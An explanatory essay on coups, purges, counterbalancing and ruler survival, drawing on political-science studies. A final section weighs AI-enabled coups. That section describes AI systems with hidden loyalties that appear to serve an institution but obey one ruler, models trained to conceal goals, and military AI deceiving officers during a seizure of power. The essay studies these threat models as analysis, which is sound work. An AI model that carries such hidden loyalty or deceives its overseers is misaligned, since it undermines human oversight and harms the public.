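In most of the countries, ministers became more likely to lose their posts the longer they served. The risk typically rose by about half between the first and fifth years. In some countries, it fell again later.

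This pattern is surprising because the early exit of insecure ministers should by itself lower the average risk. Something about long service must have made ministers more vulnerable, at least for a time.

Francois and colleagues argue that experienced ministers are a greater threat to leaders. In their model, a minister needs connections inside the government to organise a coup, and he gains more of them each year. Ministers in important posts such as defence or finance gain them faster than those in minor posts such as sport. Each year's gain is drawn at random from an exponential distribution, so small gains are common and large ones rare. The minister can mount a coup once his total reaches a fixed threshold.

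The table shows how quickly this could happen, using invented average yearly gains of 0.2 in a junior post and 0.4 in a senior one.

| Years in post | Junior minister able to mount a coup | Senior minister able to mount a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 54% |
| 5 | 44% | 89% |

A ruler who anticipates this replaces the minister with a newcomer, who has no such connections yet. The ruler does not have to do so forever, because a minister also needs a motive for a coup. As Francois and colleagues explain in a later version of the paper, a minister's post becomes more valuable as he gains experience, while a coup would leave him in charge of a new and fragile regime. The minister may eventually prefer to keep his post even if he could seize power. They call this point a "safe date", and it would explain why dismissals later become less frequent in some countries. Their estimates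 also suggest that the risk of dismissal rises more steeply for senior ministers and starts to fall sooner.

The inner circle of a new usurper has little to lose by turning against him. A minister's post is secure only if the ruler is, and the ministers of a ruler who has just seized power may soon be ousted with him anyway.

A competing explanation is that rulers gradually learn which ministers are incompetent or disloyal. Francois and colleagues tested models of this kind, which fitted the data less well. But the researchers observed dismissals, not plots, so the link between experience and the ability to mount a coup remains an inference. A ruler might also replace ministers after a few years to share the spoils among more factions.

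Their model cannot explain how ministers succeed in overthrowing a ruler, either. In the model, the ruler knows exactly how dangerous each minister is and always acts in time, so the coups that do occur are treated as outside shocks. In Svolik's model, allies and rulers act under uncertainty, so a ruler can misjudge the danger. The cabinet data also cover the less dangerous group of insiders. In Archigos, soldiers removed 292 leaders and other government actors removed only 42, but a list of ministers leaves out most troop commanders.

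Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a theoretical paper, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, on whether a ruler facing such threats should have a powerful deputy at all. A capable deputy helps the ruler govern but may be able to replace him. In their model, most rulers who choose a deputy pick someone neither incompetent nor brilliant, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. More competent rulers can accept more competent deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü. Similarly, in the cabinet data, African leaders who came to office with more experience of government appointed more experienced ministers.

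The least competent rulers in the model have no deputy, because they would have to give up too much to keep him loyal. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who seized power in Uganda in 1971. Amin had no regular deputy in his eight years in power and often served as his own minister of defence. His inner circle never managed to remove him. Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove him out in 1979.

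## Do purges, rival guards and ruling parties keep them in office?

Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles drove Idi Amin from power in 1979. He went abroad and died in Saudi Arabia in 2003. Many overthrown rulers fare worse. For leaders who held power between 1919 and 2003, Goemans recorded the most severe punishment each suffered in the year after losing office.

| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
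|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregularly | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

About half of the irregularly removed leaders who were punished stayed alive and out of prison, because exile counts as punishment and includes fleeing abroad or taking refuge in an embassy. Forty percent of leaders removed irregularly were punished with prison or death, compared with 2.5 percent of those removed regularly. Goemans's explanation is that a deposed leader might rally his supporters and return, so whoever overthrew him has a reason to prevent him from doing so.

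Fear of punishment can make a usurper refuse to leave even when his position is weak. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to him, a safe retirement 60, and punishment nothing. If he trusts an offer of safe retirement, he will refuse it only if his chance of holding on is above 60 percent. If he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his successors will break the promise, the offer is worth 30, and that threshold falls to 30 percent. Paul-Henri Damiba accepted such a guarantee in Burkina Faso in 2022. Liberia's president Charles Taylor accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, and Nigeria gave him up for trial less than three years later.

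A usurper who steps down might be less safe than the table suggests, even if his successors mean to keep a promise of safety. Most of the leaders who left office regularly had also entered it regularly, and few of them had killed or jailed a predecessor. Goemans does not report separately what happened to usurpers who stepped down.

A usurper has reason to repress his opponents harshly, partly because his own officers may read restraint as weakness. *Tenure through Tyranny?*, which covers 69 African and Latin American states from 1990 to 2006, links coups to government repression that seems weaker than a challenge would normally provoke. But a ruler may also hold back because his troops are unwilling to fire, in which case their disloyalty could explain both the restraint and the coup.

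A leader who seized power may also start a conflict abroad, which lets him send suspect units to the front. Goemans estimates that an autocrat who seized power and stays at peace has a 9 percent chance of irregular removal in his first year. The estimate is 8 percent if he starts an international crisis and loses it without going to war, and 24 percent if he loses a war. A leader who expects prison or death anyway may accept that risk. Goemans counts the Falklands War among the conflicts that leaders started in order to prevent a coup. Argentina's ruler, General Leopoldo Galtieri, lost power within days of his army's surrender there in June 1982.

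### Purges

Most rulers try to remove rivals from posts in which they could organise a coup before resorting to war. Researchers disagree about how harsh a removal must be to count as a purge. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some require prison or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Baturo and Olar warn that studies may fail to distinguish purges from ordinary reshuffles.

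Dismissing a powerful officer can provoke the coup the ruler fears. In October 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had occupied the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. João Bernardo Vieira, who had taken power in Guinea-Bissau by coup in 1980, dismissed his chief of staff in 1998. The officer rebelled, and the war that followed ended Vieira's rule.

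Both cases come from *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016), which asks why any ruler would take this risk. Sudduth argues that rulers purge when a coup is least likely to succeed, whereas the usual answer had been that they purge when they most fear one.

The argument rests on a model with two periods. In the first, the ruler chooses how heavily to purge, and the elite, meaning the officers and officials who could remove him, either tolerates the purge or attempts a coup. The purge weakens the elite only in the second period, because dismissed officers keep their influence for a while. If p₁ is a coup's chance of success now, p₂ its chance later without a purge, and c the size of the purge, the later chance falls to p₂/(1 + c). The elite waits as long as this is at least as good as p₁, so the largest purge it will tolerate is:

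c = p₂/p₁ − 1

The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Coup's chance now | Chance later without a purge | Largest purge the elite tolerates | Chance later after that purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 3 | 10% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.33 | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | None | The elite strikes now |

A ruler can therefore keep his rivals as weak as they are now, but he cannot weaken them further without provoking a coup. If they are about to grow weaker anyway, as in the last row, they attack even if he leaves them alone. In Svolik's model, allies tolerate a power grab because they cannot see it clearly, whereas in Sudduth's they see it and wait for a better moment. Sudduth's model fits the many rulers who purge in public, such as Kim Jong-un of North Korea, who dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting.

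Sudduth argues that a successful coup temporarily weakens the new ruler's rivals in this way. As in the signalling argument, the coup shows his strength for a while, so an officer who wants to remove him doubts that others would join. The new ruler should therefore purge early, before his rivals regain their confidence.

Sudduth searched news reports for purges of officers and security ministers under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, and found them in 320 of 3,200 yearly records, or one in ten. The count leaves out men whom a new ruler punished for fighting against him during the coup. Until about their sixth year in office, leaders who had entered by coup were significantly more likely than other dictators to purge. Until about their third year, they were also significantly less likely to fall to a coup.

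Goemans found that usurpers were in most danger at the start. This does not necessarily contradict the lower early risk, because Goemans counted rebellions and assassinations as well as coups, and compared usurpers with democratic leaders as well as with dictators. Sudduth's result is also consistent with Sudduth and Bell's later finding that leaders who entered by irregular reorganisation, such as a reshuffling coup, face significantly more danger from insiders than leaders who replaced a regime, but only after about three years in office. The lower early risk is an average, however, and Damiba's own junta removed him in his ninth month.

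In a second test, rulers purged more often, and removed higher-ranking officers, when the risk of a coup was below its usual level for their country. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test partly repeats the first. Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth estimated it from factors that included how the leader came to power and how long they had been in office.

The most dangerous rivals of new usurpers may be among the people who helped them take power. Goldring and Matthews report in *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (2021) that dictators are more likely to purge "first-generation" elites, whose connections to other powerful people give them bargaining power. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan by coup in 1969, later dismissed three of the officers who had plotted with him. One of them, Major Hashem el Atta, attempted a coup in 1971, but most other officers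 refused to join him, and Nimeiry had him executed.

Evidence about when rulers purge does not show that purges keep them in power. If rulers purge when they are already safe, those who purge will outlast those who don't, even if the purges have no effect on survival.

The most direct evidence on purges comes from leaders who had just survived a coup attempt. Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, found that authoritarian leaders who purged after a failed coup stayed in office longer, and that harsher purges went with longer tenures. Democratic leaders who purged did not stay longer. Changes in military spending did not lengthen leaders' tenures either, which suggests that buying the army's loyalty does not easily substitute for a purge.

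In Sudduth's model, too, a failed coup is a good time to purge, because the plotters have revealed themselves and lost. But only a ruler with firm control of his security forces can punish a large part of his officer corps. That control probably explains some of the extra years in office that Easton and Siverson found after harsh purges. Abdourahamane Tiani replaced Niger's armed forces chief after the mutiny of August 2026, and his case may test whether a ruler without such control can purge safely.

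### Rival armed units

A ruler who cannot safely dismiss his generals can create another force to oppose them, which researchers call counterbalancing. Presidential guards, militarised police and militias have all served this purpose. These units report to the ruler through their own commanders, so a plotter in the regular army has to defeat them or win them over.

De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) tested the use of rival security forces with yearly data on states' forces and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had rival forces, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Guards whose pay and status depend on the ruler, for example, have something to lose if the army takes over. De Bruin found less support for the idea that separate forces have trouble coordinating a plot.

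But rulers with rival forces did not face fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt the following year. Army officers may see the new unit as a threat to their position and act before it is ready. Sudduth describes the same problem with purges, which provoke rivals before they protect the ruler.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that nearly half of coup attempts succeed. To see how the two effects combine, suppose that a ruler without a guard faces a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed. Suppose also that creating a guard doubles the chance of an attempt for one year and permanently cuts the success rate to 30 percent.

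| Situation | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Yearly risk of overthrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| First year of the guard | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Later years | 4% | 30% | 1.2% |

With the rival guard, the ruler has about a 7 percent chance of falling to a coup over five years, compared with 10 percent without it. The guard lowers his risk overall but raises it in the first year. A new usurper, whose early months may already be unsafe, has to decide whether to accept that added risk.

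*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) returns to the question of timing by examining how dictators manage to divide their forces despite the risk of retaliation, and how a failed coup affects their efforts.

The next usurper can also come from the guard itself, as Tiani did in Niger. De Bruin's results on success rates are averages across coup attempts by any unit, so they are little evidence that a ruler is safe from his own guard.

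### Ruling parties

Parties protect leaders differently, by giving many civilians a stake in the regime. Members hold jobs and expect promotion, and officers who seized the palace would still have to deal with thousands of organised supporters. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz argue in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) that dictators who came to power with soldiers' help often create a party afterwards as a counterweight to the army. Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in Congo in 1965, founded a party two years later and made every citizen a member. He ruled until rebels drove him out in 1997.

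In Sudduth and Bell's model, dictators with a party have about an eighth of the odds of removal by outsiders, about half the odds of removal by insiders and nearly three times the odds of resigning voluntarily, compared with dictators without one. The table applies these ratios to a hypothetical ruler, leaving out natural death, assassination and foreign attack.

| Outcome in a given year | Without a party | With a party |
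|---|---|---|
| Stays in office | 84% | 77% |
| Outsiders remove him | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insiders remove him | 4% | 1.7% |
| Resigns | 8% | 21% |

In this example, the party cuts the yearly chance of forced removal from 8 percent to about 2 percent but makes the ruler more likely to leave office overall. Regular departures rarely lead to prison or death, so a party might benefit a ruler mainly by making his exit safer. It therefore has both advantages and drawbacks for a usurper who intends to stay for life.

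The estimate for insiders may overstate how much parties protect leaders from them, because some of the extra resignations may really be removals by insiders, as Khrushchev's was.

The model also includes only whether a party exists, so it treats an old party that chose the ruler the same as one that an officer founded after his coup. The old party may protect its leader better. A usurper who builds a national party was also probably stronger than most to begin with.

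### Loyal but less able subordinates

Purges, guards and parties all leave the ruler with posts to fill. Appointing able people strengthens possible rivals, but choosing people for their loyalty may leave him with incompetent officers and ministers.

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why ability can make a subordinate less loyal. An able security chief is better at judging which plots will succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betraying the leader.

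The colonel in the earlier example plots only if the chance of success is above about 43 percent. Suppose that half of the plots he hears about have a 70 percent chance of success and half have a 10 percent chance. An able colonel can tell them apart and joins the strong ones, but a less able colonel sees every plot as having a 40 percent chance, so he always stays loyal. Both men want the same things, so the ruler is safer with the less able colonel only because that colonel judges plots poorly.

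Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable dictators to sacrifice the most competence for loyalty. Many new usurpers are weak and vulnerable, but they also most need a capable army if they face a rebellion or start a war. In Goemans's model, the risk of irregular removal is about eight times as high for a leader who has just lost a war as for a similar leader at peace.

Purges may also damage the work of officials who keep their posts. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (2026), which studies purges of officials in China, argues that many of the important consequences of state violence may be indirect. For instance, an officer who has seen his colleagues disappear may stop reporting bad news, so the ruler would learn of a defeat or a mutiny too late.

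### Does removing one threat create another?

The measures that best protect a ruler from one kind of enemy may help another kind. Smith (2023) describes a theory in which rulers who mainly fear a coup shrink the coalition they reward, while those who mainly fear a revolution widen it. If that theory is right, a ruler who faces both dangers cannot fully protect himself from either. In work discussed by H-Diplo/ISSF, Sheena Greitens similarly argues that dictators design their security forces around the threats they consider most pressing.

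Philip Roessler applied this reasoning to ethnic politics in Africa. In Zhu's summary of the argument, a ruler who shuts rival groups out of government makes it harder for them to organise a coup but may increase the risk of civil war. Excluded leaders lose access to troops in the capital but keep their followers in the provinces. A ruler might accept this trade-off because a coup can remove him overnight, whereas a rebellion usually takes months or years to reach him.

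Rival armed units can have a similar effect. In a later book on 110 countries over fifty years, De Bruin argues that the incentives that lead guards to resist a coup can also prolong the fighting until it becomes a civil war. Sudduth (2020) reports in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime, and that nearly a quarter of the attempts since 1950 took place during one. Rulers who accept a higher risk of rebellion to reduce the risk of a coup may therefore face both risks.

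As rulers concentrate power in their own hands, the way rivals try to remove them may change. According to PoliSciData's summary of a study of autocracies from 1946 to 2010 by John Chin and co-authors, insiders use coups that replace the ruler but keep the regime when he has little personal control. As his control grows, replacing him alone becomes harder, and they turn to coups that overthrow the whole regime. Where his control is greatest, even those coups are too risky, and rivals increasingly turn to assassination.

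A ruler can still be better off when one kind of threat replaces another. Assassins removed only 19 of the 773 dictators in Sudduth and Bell's data, so a ruler whose enemies are left with no better method than assassination is probably safer than before.

Competing risks can also make one threat appear to have replaced another when it has not. Suppose a ruler faces a 6 percent yearly risk of removal by insiders and a 2 percent risk of removal by rebels. If a purge eliminates the risk from insiders, rebels will account for all forced removals of rulers like him, up from a quarter, although they are no more dangerous than before. To show that the purge created a threat, a researcher would have to find that the yearly risk from rebels had risen above 2 percent.

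### Idi Amin

Amin commanded Uganda's army under President Milton Obote, who tried to undermine him. But Amin kept the support of most of the soldiers, and in January 1971 he took power while Obote was at a summit in Singapore. Obote had moved against a rival who was still strong enough to oust him, which rulers in Sudduth's model avoid doing.

Amin then did what the model predicts a successful usurper will do. Within months his men had killed large numbers of soldiers from the Acholi and the Langi (Obote's own people), two northern peoples prominent in the army he inherited. He replaced them with men from his own north-western region and recruits from Sudan and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). No coup removed him in those vulnerable early years.

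But the purge gave his enemies abroad more recruits. Survivors joined Obote in Tanzania, and in September 1972 exiles invaded Uganda and failed. This fits Roessler's argument that excluded groups turn from palace coups to armed rebellion, though Obote would probably have tried to return anyway.

By 1978 Amin was much weaker, with the economy collapsing and the army restless. Goemans describes how Amin purged his inner circle, above all General Mustafa Adrisi, his vice-president and long-time second in command. (Amin therefore did have a deputy at times, though Gehlbach's use of him as an example might suggest otherwise.) After Adrisi was badly hurt in a suspicious car accident, his supporters in two of the army's best regiments revolted. Amin crushed the revolt, and survivors fled into Tanzania.

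Amin sent troops after them, and the troops occupied the Kagera salient, a strip of Tanzanian territory. When the Tanzanians recovered it, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an area where no Tanzanian troops had been. Tanzanian commanders concluded that Amin's men had executed mutineers and left the bodies to look like battle casualties.

Goemans treats the invasion as an attempt to deal with the threat from Amin's own army. The sources he cites include Obote, who called it a desperate measure to save Amin from the results of his own plots, though Obote had good reason to present it that way. Amin claimed that he was only keeping exiles from infiltrating Uganda. Other writers have suggested that he wanted to let his soldiers plunder. These motives are compatible, and all stem from Amin's fear of armed Ugandans.

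Tanzania's army advanced into Uganda with the exiles, Amin's forces fell apart despite help from Libya, and Kampala fell in April 1979. His fall will be attributed to a foreign state in a dataset that records only who removed him. Yet the war grew out of a quarrel with his own officers, so the insiders who failed to overthrow him still had a large part in his fall. The case also shows that the timing of a purge matters, since Amin kept power when he purged from strength in 1971 but set off a mutiny when he purged from weakness in 1978.

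### Rulers with few rivals left

Unlike Amin, some rulers who purged their rivals, such as Stalin and Hafez al-Assad, died in office. But these examples are weak evidence of the odds of survival, because such men are famous for having survived so long, and rulers whose purges failed in the first year are mostly forgotten.

Rulers also never seem to finish eliminating rivals. In Sudduth's data on purges, the more often a ruler had purged, the more likely he was to do it again, even after allowing for the other factors in the model. This may be partly because some rulers are more suspicious or more violent than others. But every dismissed commander also has to be replaced, and his successor in time gains the troops and connections that made him dangerous. Large violent purges also require a secret police that the ruler already controls, so he still depends on the people who carry them out.

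A ruler who could prevent every coup and impeachment would still be exposed to protests, rebellions, assassinations and foreign attacks. These account for 102 of the 270 forced removals in Sudduth and Bell's data, or 38 percent, which gives a rough idea of how much danger would remain.

That figure assumes that the remaining threats stay the same. They might be much smaller for a ruler whose soldiers would always obey him, since some uprisings succeed only because the army stops shooting, as it did in Romania in 1989. They could be larger if the ruler had ruined his army to control it.

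## Could AI replace the people who usually remove such a leader?

Nobody has yet seized a country by using AI systems in place of human supporters, so there is no record of how long such a ruler would last. The argument that he would be safer than past usurpers is based on why they fell. They depended on people who could turn against them, and a ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would depend on fewer people.

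Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe these mechanisms in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus on how a small group could take power and how to prevent it, with much less on how long the group would keep it. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they judged that this would require abilities far beyond those of existing systems.

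### Which seizures would count as irregular entry?

A general or the head of an AI company who used AI to overthrow a government, and then ruled, would enter office irregularly. A president who took office lawfully and then used AI to free himself from the courts and the legislature would still be coded as having entered regularly, as other leaders who overstay are.

That exception matters because sitting presidents are central to the argument. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson notes that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but look weaker against leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power, as in Venezuela. He thinks AI would make this kind of takeover more likely. Zhu's autocoup leaders, who lasted about twice as long as coup leaders, are a closer historical comparison for such a president than usurpers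 as a whole.

Some cases would be hard to code. A company head might secretly control the army's AI systems and leave the elected president in place. Archigos's coders would then have to list him as the effective leader, as they did Rafael Trujillo for the years when others held the Dominican presidency, but they could do so only if they found out. Davidson and colleagues also describe a company that grows faster than the rest of the economy until it controls most of a nation's resources, perhaps without breaking any law. Its head could come to rule the country without an irregular entry.

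### How AI could weaken each threat

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out his policies and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson and colleagues argue that this spreads power through society, because these people can refuse to cooperate. They describe three ways advanced AI could change that.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He would then be less vulnerable to soldiers refusing orders, which helped bring down Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. He would also be less vulnerable to officials resigning in protest, leaving work undone and perhaps telling the public why.

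A head of state might be able to demand obedience from military AI openly. Davidson points out on the AXRP podcast that nobody has expected drones to check whether an order is legal, so a president could present obedience to the commander-in-chief as the normal rule. A government that feared a foreign rival could also deploy the systems before anyone had settled whose orders they should refuse.

Second, someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to the ruler. These would be most useful against insiders. Officers planning a coup might count on the army's AI systems to join them or stay out of the fight, and learn too late that the systems obeyed the ruler.

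Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, so a hidden loyalty in an AI system is more than speculation. But Davidson and colleagues considered the deception in models of early 2025 basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to plant a hidden loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing. They worry about later systems, especially once AI does most AI development and few people are left to inspect it.

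Third, a few people might have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. It could help them watch for plots, outmanoeuvre opponents and develop weapons, which would weaken the threats from insiders, crowds and rebels. The colonel in the earlier example had an even chance of success only if two other commanders joined him. If the ruler could monitor officers' conversations, it would be more dangerous for the colonel to ask them, and the ruler might stop the plot without dismissing anyone.

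The argument that AI could replace these people depends in large part on how big an AI workforce could be. Davidson and colleagues cite a projection that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-equivalent copies. This estimate spans a factor of 10,000 and covers only mental work. A million copies could read every official's messages, but they would need robots for physical tasks such as guarding a bridge.

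### How many past removals would this have prevented?

Archigos records the type of actor behind 501 forced removals, which gives a rough idea of how much of the historical danger to leaders AI might affect.

| Routes closed | Removals by those routes | Share of all 501 | Removals by other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The military, other government actors and power struggles within the military | 334 | 67% | 167 |
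| The same, plus protest and rebellion | 419 | 84% | 82 |

The last 82 leaders fell to foreign states, lone assassins or other means.

The 501 include elected presidents as well as usurpers, and the calculation assumes that AI would completely close the routes it affects and leave the others unchanged. The figure therefore doesn't show that a ruler with loyal AI would be 84 percent less likely to fall.

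Even if it did, a ruler who no longer faced coups would stay in office longer and so face the other dangers for longer. The next table shows the effect of these competing risks. It takes the rough rate calculated earlier for usurpers, 9.5 irregular exits per 100 years of rule, treats it as a yearly risk, and divides it in the same proportions as the 501 removals. It leaves out natural deaths and regular departures, and including them would lower all the totals.

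| Routes closed | Yearly risk of forced removal | Removed within 20 years, per 100 rulers | By protesters or rebels | By foreign states, assassins or other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 86 | 15 | 14 |
| Military and government | 3.2% | 47 | 24 | 23 |
| Those, plus protest and rebellion | 1.6% | 27 | 0 | 27 |

Closing the first five routes cuts the yearly risk of falling by 84 percent, but the number of rulers who fall within twenty years drops by only about two-thirds, from 86 to 27. Nearly twice as many rulers as before fall to foreign states, assassins and other means, even though the yearly risk from these is no higher.

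The remaining dangers might also grow, since enemies who cannot use one method may try another, as happened to some rulers who relied on purges and rival guards. An officer who sees no chance of a coup could join exiles abroad or look for an assassin. If a quarter of the 419 blocked removals happened another way, there would still be 187 removals, a reduction of 63 percent. The remaining dangers would have to grow to about six times their historical level to cancel the benefit.

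The calculation could also understate the benefit to a ruler, because machines that would fire whenever ordered could protect him from crowds as well as from his army.

The danger from foreign states would depend on which country the leader ruled. Davidson and colleagues argue that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to domination of the rest of the world, and that the coup's leaders might then stay in power indefinitely. If they controlled only one state, other states could still prevent their rule from becoming permanent.

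### While the ruler still needs people

Taking power requires much less automation than keeping it. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene. Davidson suggests on AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing. Someone could therefore seize a country while its army and workforce were still mostly human.

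A new ruler would then have to govern the country. Davidson gives the example of a junta in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with its rule, and the country could not function well without their cooperation. He argues that sufficiently powerful AI could replace these people, but until it did, a new ruler would depend on them as much as the junta did.

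The people most dangerous to a leader might be the last he could replace. Software can take over desk work as soon as it is good enough, but replacing soldiers, electricians and dock workers also requires large numbers of robots, and factories to build them. If AI replaced officials first, it would at first remove a threat that accounts for only 8 percent of the 501 removals, while soldiers account for 58 percent. Better surveillance could weaken the threat from soldiers sooner, and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to speed up military technology so much that soldiers might become replaceable soon after officials.

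Officers would also have a reason to act before the robots arrived. In Sudduth's model of purges, officers attempt a coup immediately if they expect its chance of success to fall. Replacing troops with robots would lower that chance even if no officer lost his post. Army officers could also see a robot force as a threat like the rival armed units in De Bruin's study, where creating such units made coup attempts more likely the following year.

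Similarly, if the colonel expects robots to take over his garrison and leave him with nothing, he has less to lose, so the chance of success he needs before plotting falls from 43 to 29 percent.

However, an officer can react only to a threat he recognises. He might accept autonomous weapons because a foreign enemy has them, or believe that the normal chain of command controls them. Hidden loyalties in these systems would be especially useful to a ruler because his officers could go on thinking they were as strong as ever. In Svolik's terms, the ruler could become an established autocrat without the series of visible power grabs that might provoke his allies.

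Davidson and colleagues point out that the ruler could later replace even his closest allies with loyal AI. This would make his promises to the people helping him seize power even harder to believe than other dictators' promises. They could refuse to help, or help and then remove him before he replaced them.

Technicians would be a new group of insiders. Anyone able to change whose orders the AI systems obey would be in much the same position as the commander of the capital's garrison. There might be only a few of them, which would make them easier to watch and reward but give each more power. A company head could reduce their number by having AI develop the next generation of systems, though he would then depend on systems that fewer people understood.

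How dangerous these insiders would be also depends on how a country organises control of its military AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. Under one of their proposals, junior officers would each control a small group of weapons, so a senior commander would need their cooperation to use them all. If that system survived a seizure of power, the officers could still refuse the new ruler's orders or combine against him, however capable the weapons were.

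Ordinary workers could resist by striking. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make strikes ineffective by doing the strikers' jobs. They also argue that taxes on AI companies could make a government less dependent on its citizens for money, as oil revenue does in some countries. But these changes need not happen together. A government could earn most of its money from data centres while still relying on people to run the power stations that supply them.

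### Would the seizure deter challengers?

In Sudduth and Bell's account, replacing a whole regime deters outsiders for some years because it shows how many people would risk their lives for the new leader. A ruler who took power with machines would not have shown that kind of support.

However, a leader who seized power with autonomous weapons might discourage rivals just as much, because a rival who has watched those weapons defeat the army has good reason to expect the same result next time. This deterrent usually fades partly because human supporters can grow disillusioned or quarrel over the spoils. Machines that reliably obeyed one person would not do this, so the deterrent might last longer.

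Whether the machines deter rivals depends on whether the rivals believe the ruler still controls them. They could see the weapons in a parade without learning whose orders the weapons would follow in a crisis. Suppose the colonel thinks a plot has a 10 percent chance of success if the ruler controls the weapons and a 70 percent chance if he doesn't. These numbers, like the others in the colonel's case, are invented.

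| Colonel's estimate of the chance that the ruler controls the weapons | Plot's overall chance of success | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | Stay loyal |
| 40% | 46% | Plot |

Doubt can therefore protect the ruler as long as rivals think he is probably in control. But one public failure could change many rivals' minds at once, because they would all be relying on that same belief.

The method of seizure would also affect what rivals learned from it. A ruler who secretly subverted the army's systems would have shown mainly that someone could subvert them, and less about his own strength than if he had openly defeated resistance. Others with the necessary skills might try the same, much as officers can learn from an ordinary coup which units will follow them.

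A third possibility is that he took power by creating a false impression of support. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, the claim becomes more believable, and a minority can win even if most soldiers dislike the result.

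AI could help plotters convince officers that their colleagues will support a coup by giving the plotters more control over what officers see and hear. But this deception would not give the new ruler loyal troops. Once officers discovered that most of their colleagues had never supported him, a challenger could lead them to expect support for a coup against him. He would then face as much danger from a human army as any other usurper.

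Sudduth and Bell's results suggest that even a clear show of strength might not protect a leader from insiders. That would matter a great deal to a ruler who had taken power before he could replace them, but little to one who no longer needed them.

### Digital repression and survival so far

The available measurements cover less powerful technology and rulers who still relied on people. Most also predate 2025, so they are best read as evidence about the past.

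*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It combines expert ratings of six practices: monitoring, censoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and providing state-controlled alternatives to social media. The table shows the estimated effects of a one-unit increase on the combined scale, slightly more than a standard deviation.

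| Outcome in a given year | Average chance | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| At least one anti-government protest | 58% | 4 to 6 points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | 3.7% | 1.3 points lower |
| Regime collapse, comparing the same regime over time | 3.7% | Close to zero |

A fall of 1.3 points from 3.7 would be a reduction of about a third, but the evidence for it is weak. The result was not statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used two other standard methods, and regimes that rely on digital repression may last longer for other reasons. Comparing each regime with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between countries, showed no significant effect. However, the data contain only 41 collapses, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

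The results for protest are firmer, because protests are much more common than collapses and the finding holds within regimes. Cambodia's government, for instance, increased its control of the internet after mass protests over the 2013 election, and the number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government had also used force against the protesters, so we cannot tell from this case alone how much the internet controls contributed.

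Governments still used violence alongside these measures. Frantz and colleagues found that increases in digital repression were associated with increases in torture and political killing, probably because surveillance helps a government choose its targets. Egypt's government, for example, reportedly used spyware to identify at least 33 opposition figures, but still relied on people to arrest them.

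Digital tools had already made rulers less dependent on people for surveillance before 2020. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a country of 50 million would need about 760,000 spies. With digital tools, a small group of trained officials can do much of the same work.

The best evidence on AI itself comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study used 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which government purchases also help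 the country's AI firms innovate, which could give the government better tools.

However, Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, which seldom removes a leader. The Chinese regime survived throughout the period they studied, so its record cannot show whether facial recognition made its overthrow less likely.

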